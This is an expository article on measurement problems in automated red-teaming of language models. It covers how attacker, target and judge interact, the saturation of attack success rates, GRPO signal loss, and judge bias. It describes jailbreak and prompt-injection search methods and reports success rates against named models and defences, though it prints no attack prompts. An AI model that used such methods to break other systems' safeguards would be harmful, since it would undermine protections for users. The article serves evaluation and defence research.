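# Ceiling and Floor Effects in Evaluating Automated Red-Teaming Search

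## How automated attack searches work and how they are scored

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it under controlled conditions to find inputs that make it misbehave. People first did this by hand and still do, but manual testing is slow and has to be repeated for each new model release. In automated red-teaming, a program or a language model proposes an attack, tries it on the system, and uses the result to choose what to try next. The attack is usually a jailbreak or a prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to comply with a request that its safety training should have led it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

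Developers use these searches to test models before release and, increasingly, to train them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model with computing power on the scale of some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and used the model's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

All such searches use differences in score to decide what to try next. If the system under attack refuses nearly everything, or complies with nearly everything, the attempts all score about the same. The search then has little basis for choosing between them, and two search methods get nearly identical results even if one is better.

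### One cycle of a search

The attacker is the model or program that proposes attacks. The target is the AI system under attack, including any filters around it, so testing a chatbot behind a filter tests both. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Judges make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the search. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran three judges side by side: a check for stock phrases of refusal, a trained classifier, and a language model with written scoring instructions. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) adds a fourth role, a generator that writes the attack goals and the criteria for success. Many other systems take their goals from a published list.

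A search might try to get a customer-service agent to disclose a private record. The attacker writes eight messages, and the program sends each one to the target and stores the reply. The judge scores each reply 1 if it contains the private record, which is the criterion for success here, and 0 otherwise. If three messages succeed, the search drops the other five and prompts the attacker for eight new messages that build on the successful ones. It repeats this cycle until the budget runs out.

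The search uses the differences in score among the eight messages to select between them. If all eight had failed, or all eight had succeeded, the search would have had no basis in the scores for preferring one message to another. An attacker that reads the replies may still learn something from the wording of a refusal, even when the scores are all the same.

Feedback seems to help attackers. Wallace and colleagues had an attacker query a GPT-5-series model either in independent attempts or in sequence, seeing each reply before making the next attempt. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded on more test cases, and its advantage was clearest when it had many queries.

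### Four kinds of search

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2024), a survey of the field, describes every automated method by the space it searches, its goal, and the operation that moves it from one candidate to the next. Some methods compute gradients through the target model's weights, so they cannot be used on models that testers can reach only through an interface. Four other kinds of search do not need access to the weights, and they differ mainly in what changes from one round to the next.

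Iterative prompt refinement changes the wording of a single attack. An attacker model drafts a prompt and revises it when the target refuses. The best-known example is PAIR, from 2023. Its successor, TAP, explores several revisions at once as a tree and prunes the weak branches. Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of PAIR with three lines of revision, each lasting up to three rounds, so the target gave at most nine replies per request. The process starts over with every new request, so refining attacks for a long list of requests takes a lot of work.

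Evolutionary search generates variations on a population of attacks and keeps the better ones. The population tends to fill up with near-copies of one good attack, which a quality-diversity archive prevents by keeping the best attack of each type. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack, with up to one prompt in each of the 100 cells. In each round, the search draws a prompt from the grid, has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell, and sends the result to the target model. A judge compares the target's reply with its reply to the prompt already in that cell, and the search keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe reply. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts worked against two small Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues,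 2026) extended the idea to multi-turn attacks. Its archive holds plans, each a sequence of phases with an objective and a number of turns, and the attacker improvises the wording.

In a search over attack programs, a coding agent rewrites the software that produces the prompts. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), the agent can edit only one Python file. After each edit, a fixed test program runs the file for five minutes and scores the attacks, and the edit is kept only if the score went up. Success rate makes up 60% of that score; the rest rewards variety, novelty, and coverage of harm categories and targets. To test how much the freedom to write code helped, Gautam and colleagues ran the agent for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 under three sets of permissions. In the later rounds, the agent averaged a 46% success rate when it could change only numerical settings, 64% when it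 could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite anything in the file.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a reward of 1 when the target carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. For each training case, the attacker writes a group of attempts, and the training program adjusts the attacker's weights to favour those that earned more reward than the rest of the group. The trained attacker can then write attacks for new cases without a fresh search. Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker and a varied set of defending models at the same time, so that the defenders became more resistant as the attacker improved.

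### Attack success rate

Before 2024 nearly every paper on automated red-teaming brought its own test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work and proposed a common one. HarmBench is a list of 510 harmful behaviours with a standard procedure for trying to elicit them. Its creators set aside 100 behaviours for tuning and 410 for the final test, and used the framework to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They defined the attack success rate (ASR) as

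$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the behaviour the tester wants to elicit, *g* is the attack method and *f* is the target. The method writes *N* attack prompts, $x_1$ to $x_N$. The target answers each with a reply of *T* tokens (short fragments of text), and the judge *c* returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Thirty successes in 120 prompts make an ASR of 25%. With the word-matching judges used in earlier papers, changing *T* alone could move the ASR by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes *T* at 512. It also makes the target generate deterministically, so the same prompt always gets the same reply.

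Deployed models seldom work that way. They sample their replies, and a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. ASR@*k* allows for this: it is the share of test cases in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For *n* test cases,

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t\le k \text{ on case } i \text{ succeeds}\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If every attempt on a case has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nguyen and colleagues work out an example: an attack that succeeds 1% of the time per attempt succeeds about 60% of the time over 90 attempts, though the attack itself is no better.

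Real test cases differ in *p*, and the gap between ASR@1 and ASR@*k* can indicate how. The best attacker that Yin and colleagues trained reached an ASR@1 of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, on a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases. If each attempt had an 18.3% chance of success in every case, ten independent attempts would have broken about 87% of the cases. The measured 45% means that the successes were concentrated in some cases, while all ten attempts failed in more than half.

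The meaning of *k* varies, so it needs a definition every time. Under the definition above, the success rate can only rise as *k* grows. In *The Great Pretender* (2026) it falls, because a larger *k* makes the test stricter by filtering out prompts that passed only by chance.

### Ceiling and floor effects

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits with tests, a test that is far too easy produces a ceiling effect, in which nearly all the scores lie at the top of the scale and no longer show differences between the people tested. If a teacher gives a class of thirty teenagers a test of single-digit sums, all thirty may get full marks even though some are better at mathematics than others. A test that is far too hard produces a floor effect, as when everyone in the same class gets zero on a university paper in topology. Neither test could show whether a new textbook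 had helped the half of the class that used it.

An automated red-teaming search scores attacks by how the target responds to them. If the target complies with everything, every attack gets the top score, which is a ceiling effect. If it refuses everything, every attack gets the bottom score, which is a floor effect. Both are forms of saturation, where the measurement is stuck at one end of its scale and can't show which attacks are better. A finer scale can help, but it still has a maximum. Once prompts reach that maximum, a better prompt can't score higher, which is partly why Samvelyan and colleagues had their judge compare replies in pairs.

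An ASR of zero may accurately measure the target's safety, but it is misleading as a measure of the attacks.

### The two jobs of a target

A target can have two roles in an experiment. The replies of a development target supply the selection signal that guides the search. Testers use a held-out target only after the search, to measure the finished attacks and compare methods. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use one symbol for the system on which a method constructs its attacks and another for the system whose success rate the tester reports. The two systems may be the same, as when a tester cares about only one product. The notation separates the prompts and the judge in the same way.

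Gautam and colleagues used an agent to develop one set of attacks against four mid-strength models and a second set against two stronger ones, then tested the attacks on eleven models from five families. On models not used in the search, the first set beat the strongest existing benchmark by an average of 17 percentage points.

Saturation causes different problems on development and held-out targets. On a saturated development target, the search stalls. The attacker keeps proposing attacks, but the scores stay flat, and by the end of the budget the attacks may be hardly better than at the start. On a saturated held-out target, the search may have gone well, but the comparison can't distinguish a strong method from a weak one because both score close to zero or close to 100%. The second problem takes less work to fix. Testers can try the finished attacks on another target with some extra queries,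 whereas a stalled search has to be run again.

The development score also cannot replace the held-out score. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed one component of their search, a critic that audited the accumulated findings every ten rounds. The success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the success rate on test cases the search had never seen fell by 17.8 points. These were new test cases rather than new targets, but with new targets too, attacks can score well in development and still generalise badly.

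The chance of saturation depends on the target model, and current models differ widely. In September 2026 Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse against six models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 violations each.

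People wrote these prompts in advance, so a good search, which adapts to the model's replies, would presumably do better. The percentages give a fair idea of what a search might face in its first round. They are not direct-request baselines (the success rates for harmful requests sent unaltered), because the prompts use 20 different tactics for winning a model's cooperation. Of twenty prompts drawn at random from the set, about nine would succeed against the open-weight model, giving a search plenty of successes and failures to compare. Against either of the two best closed models, more than 80% of such batches would contain no successes.

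Adaptive searches also score very differently across targets, sometimes close to the ceiling. Qiao and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on 159 HarmBench behaviours and reached an ASR of 35.8% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59.7% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 94.3% on the open-weight Qwen3-32B and 98.7% on the older GPT-4o. The search failed on only two behaviours on GPT-4o, so even a perfect rival could beat it by only two there, compared with 102 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

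## Why a search needs both successes and failures

When attacks are scored 0 or 1, the score differences that a search relies on are most common when about half the attacks succeed, and they become rarer as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. Near the floor, most of the search is spent looking for a first success. Near the ceiling, nearly all attacks succeed, so their scores give the search little basis for choosing between them.

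### The variance of a success-or-failure score

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average score is $p$. Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the average squared score is also $p$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

The variance $p(1-p)$ is highest at $p=0.5$, where it is 0.25. It falls to about 0.01 at $p=0.01$ and $p=0.99$, and to zero at 0 and 1. Twice the variance is the chance that two independent attempts score differently, since one must succeed and the other fail, in either order. That chance is 50% at $p=0.5$ but only about 2% at 0.01 or 0.99, so about 49 out of 50 pairs of attempts tie at those two rates.

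Part of the variance is luck. Two attempts with the same chance of success often score differently, and a search gains nothing by preferring the lucky one. To separate luck from merit, let each candidate attack have its own success probability $s$, and let $m$ be the average of $s$ over all the candidates. The variance of one attempt with a randomly chosen candidate then splits in two:

$$m(1-m)=\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{E}[s(1-s)]$$

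$\mathrm{Var}(s)$ measures the real differences between candidates, which the search is meant to find. The other term is the average noise. Neither can be negative, so $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is at most $m(1-m)$. If nearly every attempt fails, or nearly every attempt succeeds, $m(1-m)$ is close to zero, so most of the candidates must be close to equal on that target, even if they differ widely on another.

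### Informative groups in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually compares more than two attempts at a time. In the common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the attacker writes $K$ attempts on the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ the group's average reward, $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

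Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. Its probability follows in two steps. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-s)^K$, and all $K$ succeed with probability $s^K$. Every other outcome is a mixture, so the chance of an informative group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

For groups of eight the formula gives:

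| Success probability per attempt | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Informative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | under 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | under 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | under 0.1% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.99 | under 0.1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | under 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, derive the same formula for reinforcement learning in general, and call a group unanimous if all its rewards are equal. They link the formula to the variance through the expected sum of the rewards' squared distances from the group's average, which is $(K-1)s(1-s)$. For groups of eight, this sum is 1.75 at a success probability of 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.01.

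They also prove that larger groups are less likely to be unanimous whenever $s$ is strictly between 0 and 1. At $s=0.2$, the share of unanimous groups falls from 41% with four attempts to 3% with sixteen. Near the floor, however, using larger groups does little to reduce the total number of attempts needed. For very small $s$, the probability that a group is informative is close to $Ks$, so a run needs about $1/(Ks)$ groups, or $1/s$ attempts, to get one informative group. At a success probability of 0.001, a run needs roughly 125 groups of eight or 16 groups of 64, which is about 1,000 attempts either way.

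The advantage in a unanimous group is zero only by convention. Without the constant $\epsilon$ it would be zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set it to zero. *ExTra* (2026) explains that the part of the training objective that depends on reward is then zero whatever the attacker's weights are, so its gradient is zero too. The training step may still change the attacker, because many training recipes add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In a long run of failures, this penalty would, if anything, pull the attacker back toward that model.

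Giving extra weight to rare successes does not help either if every attempt fails. PISmith, the training algorithm that Yin and colleagues used, multiplies the advantage of a success when successes are scarce, but without any successes there is no positive advantage to multiply. PISmith also gives the attacker a bonus for varied output, which keeps it trying different things.

An attacker needs only a few early successes for training to work. Before training against GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin and colleagues froze two versions of their attacker and measured each on 180 tasks with ten attempts per task. One had no success in 1,800 attempts, and training it further made almost no progress. The other, which had first trained against an intermediate target, succeeded on 1.9% of its attempts, and training it further with the same algorithm and data worked.

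### Repairs for unanimous groups

Unanimous groups also cause problems outside red-teaming. A model learning mathematics always fails some problems and, later in training, always solves others. Ellison and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 17,398 mathematics problems in groups of eight. When they drew the problems uniformly, only 45.8% of the groups contained both right and wrong answers. On logic puzzles, 37.2% did.

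Some repairs change which tasks get the attempts. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two well-known examples: DAPO detects a unanimous group and samples again, while GRESO skips tasks that it predicts, from their reward history, will be uninformative. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects tasks before spending attempts on them. In the mathematics runs of Ellison and colleagues, skipping tasks in advance raised the share of mixed groups to 53.3%. Sampling again raised it only to 47.1%, because the model had already generated the unanimous groups.

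Their method, Aperture, reached 60.7%. It trains the model briefly on 512 problems, measures the success rate on every problem before and after, and favours problems whose success rate has risen from near zero without approaching 100%. Accuracy rose only modestly, from 37.7% to 39.5%, despite the large gain in mixed groups. The preparation used 14.7% as many attempts as the main run.

Other researchers leave the task alone and add something to the group. When every answer is wrong, *EmoGavel* (2026) appends the known correct answer, which supplies the missing success. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses the opposite case, in which all $G$ attempts succeeded and the trainer appends $k$ artificial failures. Each real success then has the advantage

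$$\sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}}$$

With eight successes, the advantage of each is 0.33 when the trainer adds one artificial failure and 0.97 when it adds eight, and it keeps growing as more are added. According to the paper, a larger advantage does not lead to better performance. The added failures also don't help a search choose among the eight real attempts, because all eight get the same advantage.

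A trainer can also get a signal from sources other than the current group's successes. *BV-Blend* (2026) adds a baseline from earlier results, which helps if the current group did better or worse than before but adds no signal if every attempt has failed since the start. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses a reward that combines accuracy, weighted by $\delta$, with diversity, weighted by $1-\delta$. If accuracy doesn't vary within a group, the variance of the combined reward is still $(1-\delta)^2$ times the variance of the diversity reward. RL-ZVP, another method that *EP-GRPO* describes, calculates advantages from how uncertain the model was about each token. The diversity reward and RL-ZVP both restore a gradient, but it pushes the model towards variety or uncertain choices, and only indirectly towards success.

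Red-teamers can use some of these methods. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes a search with twelve attempts per goal that leaves a group out of the update if its rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001, and that uses graded scores to keep such groups rare. But redrawing and skipping only shift effort towards tasks on which the attacker sometimes succeeds, so they don't help if the target refuses on every task. Appending the correct answer requires an attack already known to work, which someone attacking a new target usually doesn't have, since finding one is the purpose of the search.

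### Keeping the candidates that succeeded

Evolutionary search has no advantages or gradients, only a choice of which candidates to keep. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price worked out for natural selection, describes the effect of one round of selection on a population's average. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for successive generations, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends its use to learning algorithms. For a trait $z$ and a fitness $f$, the number of offspring that a candidate leaves, the average trait changes by

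$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\text{average change through mutation}$$

The covariance term is the effect of selection, which makes a trait more common when individuals with it leave more offspring. The second term covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring.

Now let a search try each candidate once and keep the ones that succeeded, unchanged. A candidate with success probability $s$ survives with probability $s$, so its expected fitness is $s$. The trait of interest is also $s$. Nothing mutates, the second term is zero, and the covariance of $s/m$ with $s$ gives the gain in average success probability:

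$$\Delta m=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{m}$$

A direct calculation gives the same result. Candidates survive in proportion to their $s$, so the survivors' average success probability is $\mathrm{E}[s^2]/m$. Since $\mathrm{E}[s^2]=m^2+\mathrm{Var}(s)$, this equals $m+\mathrm{Var}(s)/m$.

In a population near the floor, half the candidates might never succeed while the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is then 0.01 and the variance 0.0001, so the gain is 0.01 and the average doubles to 0.02. It doubles because any candidate that succeeded must come from the better half. But 50 tries produce a success only about 40% of the time. Otherwise, the search has nothing to keep and can't distinguish the better half from the worse. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, it needs about 300 tries.

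Near the ceiling, suppose half the candidates succeed 98% of the time and the other half succeed every time. The average success rate is 0.99 and the variance is again 0.0001, but the gain is 0.0001/0.99, or about 0.0001. Successes come immediately, but they give almost no information about which candidates are better because both kinds nearly always succeed. After a round of selection, the perfect candidates make up 50.5% of the population instead of 50%.

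Repeated tests of each candidate would tell the two halves apart better, but the gain would be small. Since the variance cannot exceed $m(1-m)$, the gain cannot exceed $1-m$, which is one percentage point when the average $m$ is 0.99. At the floor, where $m$ is near 0, the same bound is close to 1. If one candidate in a thousand always works and the rest never do, one round of keeping the successes raises the average from 0.001 to 1, provided the search tries that candidate.

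The formula for informative groups gives the chance that a group allows any comparison at all. It is symmetrical, so the chance is 7.7% at success rates of both 0.01 and 0.99. The formula doesn't measure how much an attacker can gain from the comparison, which at 0.99 is at most one percentage point.

Mutation makes the problem worse at the ceiling. A search has to rewrite its candidates to find anything new, and in the closest setting researchers have measured, most rewrites do harm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own task instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were improvements, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 percentage points. These were instructions for answering questions, so the figures for attacks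 may differ. But a selection gain of 0.01 percentage points could not offset even the smallest average loss, 0.2 points. Near the ceiling, a population may well drift without a visible change in its scores.

### Average and per-request saturation

A search may get no signal from a target even when the average ASR is 50%. Suppose the target always complies with 50 of 100 requests and always refuses the other 50. The overall variance is 0.25, the highest possible, but all of it lies between requests. All attempts on a given request have the same outcome, so the attacker learns nothing from a group of them, however large.

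Many mixtures of requests have an average ASR of 50%. With groups of eight, 99.2% of groups are informative if every request succeeds half the time. If half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest 90%, 57.0% are informative. The share falls to 7.7% at 1% and 99%, and to zero at 0% and 100%. This is why Yin and colleagues apply their formula to each task before averaging. The formula's curve bends downwards everywhere, so applying it to the average ASR can overestimate the share of informative groups but never underestimate it.

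The attacker with a 1.9% success rate shows how much real tasks vary in difficulty. Its ASR@10 was 6.1%, meaning it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 11 of the 180 tasks. If its successes had been spread evenly, it would have succeeded on about 31. At most 11 of the 180 groups therefore contained both successes and failures, but the attacker still improved rapidly in training, so it learned from a small part of its task list.

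Searches that score a whole attack program have a similar problem. If two programs both succeed on the same 50 easy requests and both fail on the same 50 hard ones, they tie at 50%, and the whole budget has gone to requests that don't help choose between them. Only requests on which the programs sometimes get different results help with that choice.

A success rate of exactly 0% or 100% on a request is an idealisation for any target that samples its replies. When Gautam and colleagues replayed their saved attack prompts, a prompt succeeded only about 29% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 43% against o4-mini. HarmBench generates replies deterministically, so any variation within a request must come from differences between prompts.

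### Noise in keep-or-revert searches

Gautam and colleagues' coding agent keeps or reverts each edit based on a single score. In the runs against GPT-4.1, that score could come from between about 40 and 96 attempts.

An ASR measured on $n$ attempts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 6.7 percentage points for 40 attempts at a 23% success rate. The experiment with three sets of permissions shows this noise, because all three runs began by scoring the same unedited program against the same target and got 21.1%, 30.0% and 17.1%. This 13-point spread is about what chance would produce with 40 attempts each. If a run had scored 17.1% first and then 30.0% after an edit that did nothing, the search would have kept the edit and the agent would have looked for reasons why it worked.

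Individual techniques had even fewer attempts. In one run, a technique that had succeeded six times out of six fell to four out of thirteen when the agent used it more. In another, the agent promoted a technique after three successes out of three, and it then failed twelve times out of twelve. The final comparisons used sets of 200 prompts and were much steadier, with the overall ASR varying by only 0.7 to 1.9 points (one standard deviation) between evaluations. The noise affected the path the search took much more than the measurement of its final result.

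A search that keeps an edit only when the measured success rate rises would still keep many useless edits. If an edit changes nothing, a higher score is as likely as a lower one, and the search rejects the edit if the scores tie. With 40 attempts before the edit and 40 after, the chance of keeping it is about 45% at a success rate of 23%. Near the floor, ties are more common, so the chance falls to about 24% at a success rate of 1%. But the search also rejects more good edits there. An edit that doubles the success rate from 1% to 2% has only a 42% chance of being kept, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% has a nearly 80% chance.

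The errors accumulate over a run. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the keep-if-better rule to a researcher who runs many significance tests on one dataset and accepts every significant result. In the experiments, a separate language model suggested edits to the instructions of small models. The rule used 40 questions to decide whether to keep each edit, and 120 other questions served to check the decisions. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and between 72% and 100% of them brought no improvement on the 120 checking questions. The weakest model lost 4.9 points.

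ZayxShawn's remedy is to run the old and new versions on the same questions and count only the pairs of results in which exactly one version succeeds. The new version's evidence score starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.5 each time the new version wins, and is halved each time it loses. The search accepts the edit once the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. On a saturated target, this takes many pairs because most are ties. If the old version succeeds 1% of the time and the new one 2%, independently, only about 3% of pairs count. Getting eight that count then takes about 270 pairs on average, even if the new version wins all eight.

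Hu and Tang are less optimistic about stricter rules. In their study, which followed a plan fixed in advance, none of the rules they tested beat simple keep-if-better over whole runs. A conventional significance test reduced real improvement by 7 to 12 points on a question-classification task because it also rejected edits that worked. The steady decline that ZayxShawn observed did not recur in these runs. One possible reason is that a version accepted on a lucky score is hard to replace, because later edits have to beat that score. This keeps out some useless changes and perhaps some useful ones too.

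The evidence on the scores themselves is clearer. In Hu and Tang's runs, the final score on the questions used for selection was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on unused questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and used about a tenth of the evaluation budget, but a single estimate of the improvement was still typically off by about 6 points.

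## Targets that refuse nearly everything

If a search records no successes, the target may be very hard to attack, but the attacker may also have been too weak or have declined to write attacks, or the judge may have missed successes. To tell these explanations apart, testers need a positive control, a condition in which they know that attacks succeed. If the set-up records no successes there either, something in it is broken.

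### One attacker against four chatbots

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) included such a control in a comparison of defences. ACEA is a platform on which an attacker and a defence compete over a chatbot that holds invented secrets, such as account numbers and override codes. In each round the attacker writes a message, which the defence can block, rewrite or let through. The chatbot replies, the defence may edit the reply, and a language model judges the outcome. The judge can check a suspected leak against a list of the secrets instead of guessing whether the chatbot made the data up. The paper uses "target" to mean the chatbot alone, although an attacker has to get past the defence too.

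They tested four defences against a single attacker. Two used a three-stage classifier, which checks the message for suspicious patterns and harmful intent and then searches the reply for confidential data. The other two used a deliberately minimal filter that asks a model one yes-or-no question about the message. Each design ran on a large Mistral model and on one about forty times smaller. The attacker received hints based on earlier rounds, and Shen and colleagues wiped its memory before each new pairing. Every pairing of a defence with a chatbot ran for thirty rounds, with these success rates:

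| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, large model | 0.000 | 0.033 | not run | 0.000 |
| Classifier, small model | 0.000 | 0.000 | not run | 0.000 |
| Minimal filter, large model | 0.044 | 0.000 | not run | 0.633 |
| Minimal filter, small model | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.700 |

The GPT-4o figures appear to be averages of three runs, since a single run of thirty rounds cannot produce 0.044.

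With the weakest defence, the minimal filter on the small model, the attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against Ministral 3B and in none against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 21 successes are the positive control. They show the attacker could extract secrets and the judge could recognise a leak, so a broken attacker or judge is unlikely to explain the zeros elsewhere. An independently published attack tool succeeded in 23 of 26 rounds against a weak defence on the permissive chatbot. Success on one chatbot cannot rule out a fault confined to another, such as secrets that never loaded. But the attacker succeeded once in 120 rounds against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests leaks were possible there too.

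Whether the experiment could compare the defences depended on the chatbot. With Gemini as the target, all four defences let through at most one attack in thirty, so the classifier looked no better than a filter that does almost nothing. With Ministral, the attacker never beat the classifier but beat the minimal filter about two times in three. Loosening a chatbot's instructions instead of changing the model did not help. When Shen and colleagues set GPT-4o to its most permissive preset, which encourages it to over-share under pressure, the success rate against the weakest defence was 0.100, compared with 0.133 before.

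They also conclude that the model behind a defence matters only when the design is already weak, because moving the classifier to the small model changed nothing. The data don't support a conclusion that strong. On GPT-4o and Gemini, the attacks hardly tested any of the defences. On Ministral, both versions of the classifier stopped all thirty attacks, but either could still be letting through several per cent of attacks, so these results cannot show which version is better.

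Every figure in the table outside the GPT-4o column comes from a single run. Three repeats of the weakest defence on GPT-4o gave 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200, so one run can produce a zero for a pairing in which the attacker otherwise succeeds in a fifth of the rounds. The attacker was also in a different state for the GPT-4o runs, which makes that column hard to compare with the others. The platform did not record which models served as chatbots, so Shen and colleagues identified them afterwards by matching request logs to the times of the runs. They are less sure of Gemini and Gemma, which they say ran in only one pairing each, although the table has four for Gemini. The gap between 0 and 21 successes is too wide to be explained by run-to-run noise, particularly as the other minimal filter shows nearly the same gap, but it is less certain which models produced it.

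### Which part of the target stopped the attack

A defence can look strong because the chatbot behind it refuses everything. The defence rate in ACEA is the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing. In one thirty-round run, a minimal defence scored 100% without blocking any messages, because the chatbot itself refused all thirty. A second run with a different chatbot gave the same result. Shen and colleagues therefore also report an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds in which the defence blocked the message or altered the reply. The minimal defence's attributed rate was 0%. A third-party defence that blocked all six attacks it faced scored 100% on both rates.

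The attributed rate can also mislead, because a defence that blocks every message earns 100% even if the chatbot would have refused them all. ACEA therefore sends blocked messages to the chatbot anyway and scores the replies without delivering them. If those replies are harmless, the blocks made no difference. This check doesn't work for a defence that rewrites messages, because the chatbot then answers only the rewritten version.

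A company testing its own finished product may not care which part of it stopped an attack, but it needs to know if it wants to put the same defence in front of a different chatbot.

### Replies that the judge could not score

Some attempts end without a usable verdict because the connection fails, a provider's filter cuts off the reply, or the judge returns output the program cannot read. Test software often counts these attempts as failed attacks. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), a review of tools for AI-driven security testing, reports this problem in its own evaluation of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, and works out the resulting bias.

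Let $\eta$ be the chance that the judge reports a success after a real success, and $\phi$ the chance that it reports one after a failure. Their ratio, $\Lambda=\eta/\phi$, measures how much a reported success is worth as evidence. Let $u_1$ be the share of real successes that cannot be scored and $u_0$ the same share for failures. Counting the unscoreable attempts as failures changes the ratio to

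$$\tilde\Lambda=\Lambda\cdot\frac{1-u_1}{1-u_0}$$

The ratio falls whenever $u_1$ is larger than $u_0$. Noumi and colleagues argue, but have not measured, that this is the usual case, because filters tend to interrupt the replies in which an attack was working. Their illustrative figures for a simple pattern-matching judge are $\eta=0.9$ and $\phi=0.3$, which give a ratio of 3. If 80% of successes and 10% of failures were unscoreable, the ratio would drop to 0.67, and the judge would report success more often after failed attacks than after successful ones.

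Even a judge that is always right when it reaches a verdict would give a false floor under these conditions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge can score only 10 of the 50 successes and 855 of the 950 failures. If the tester counts the 135 unscored attempts as failures, the measured success rate is 1.0% instead of 5%. A search of thirty attempts would then show no successes about 74% of the time, compared with 21% under correct scoring. Dropping the unscored attempts raises the measured rate only to 1.2% (10 of 865). The tester can honestly report only a range, from 1.0% if all 135 failed to 14.5% if all of them succeeded. Noumi and colleagues likewise want unscoreable attempts reported as a separate outcome that limits what the test covered.

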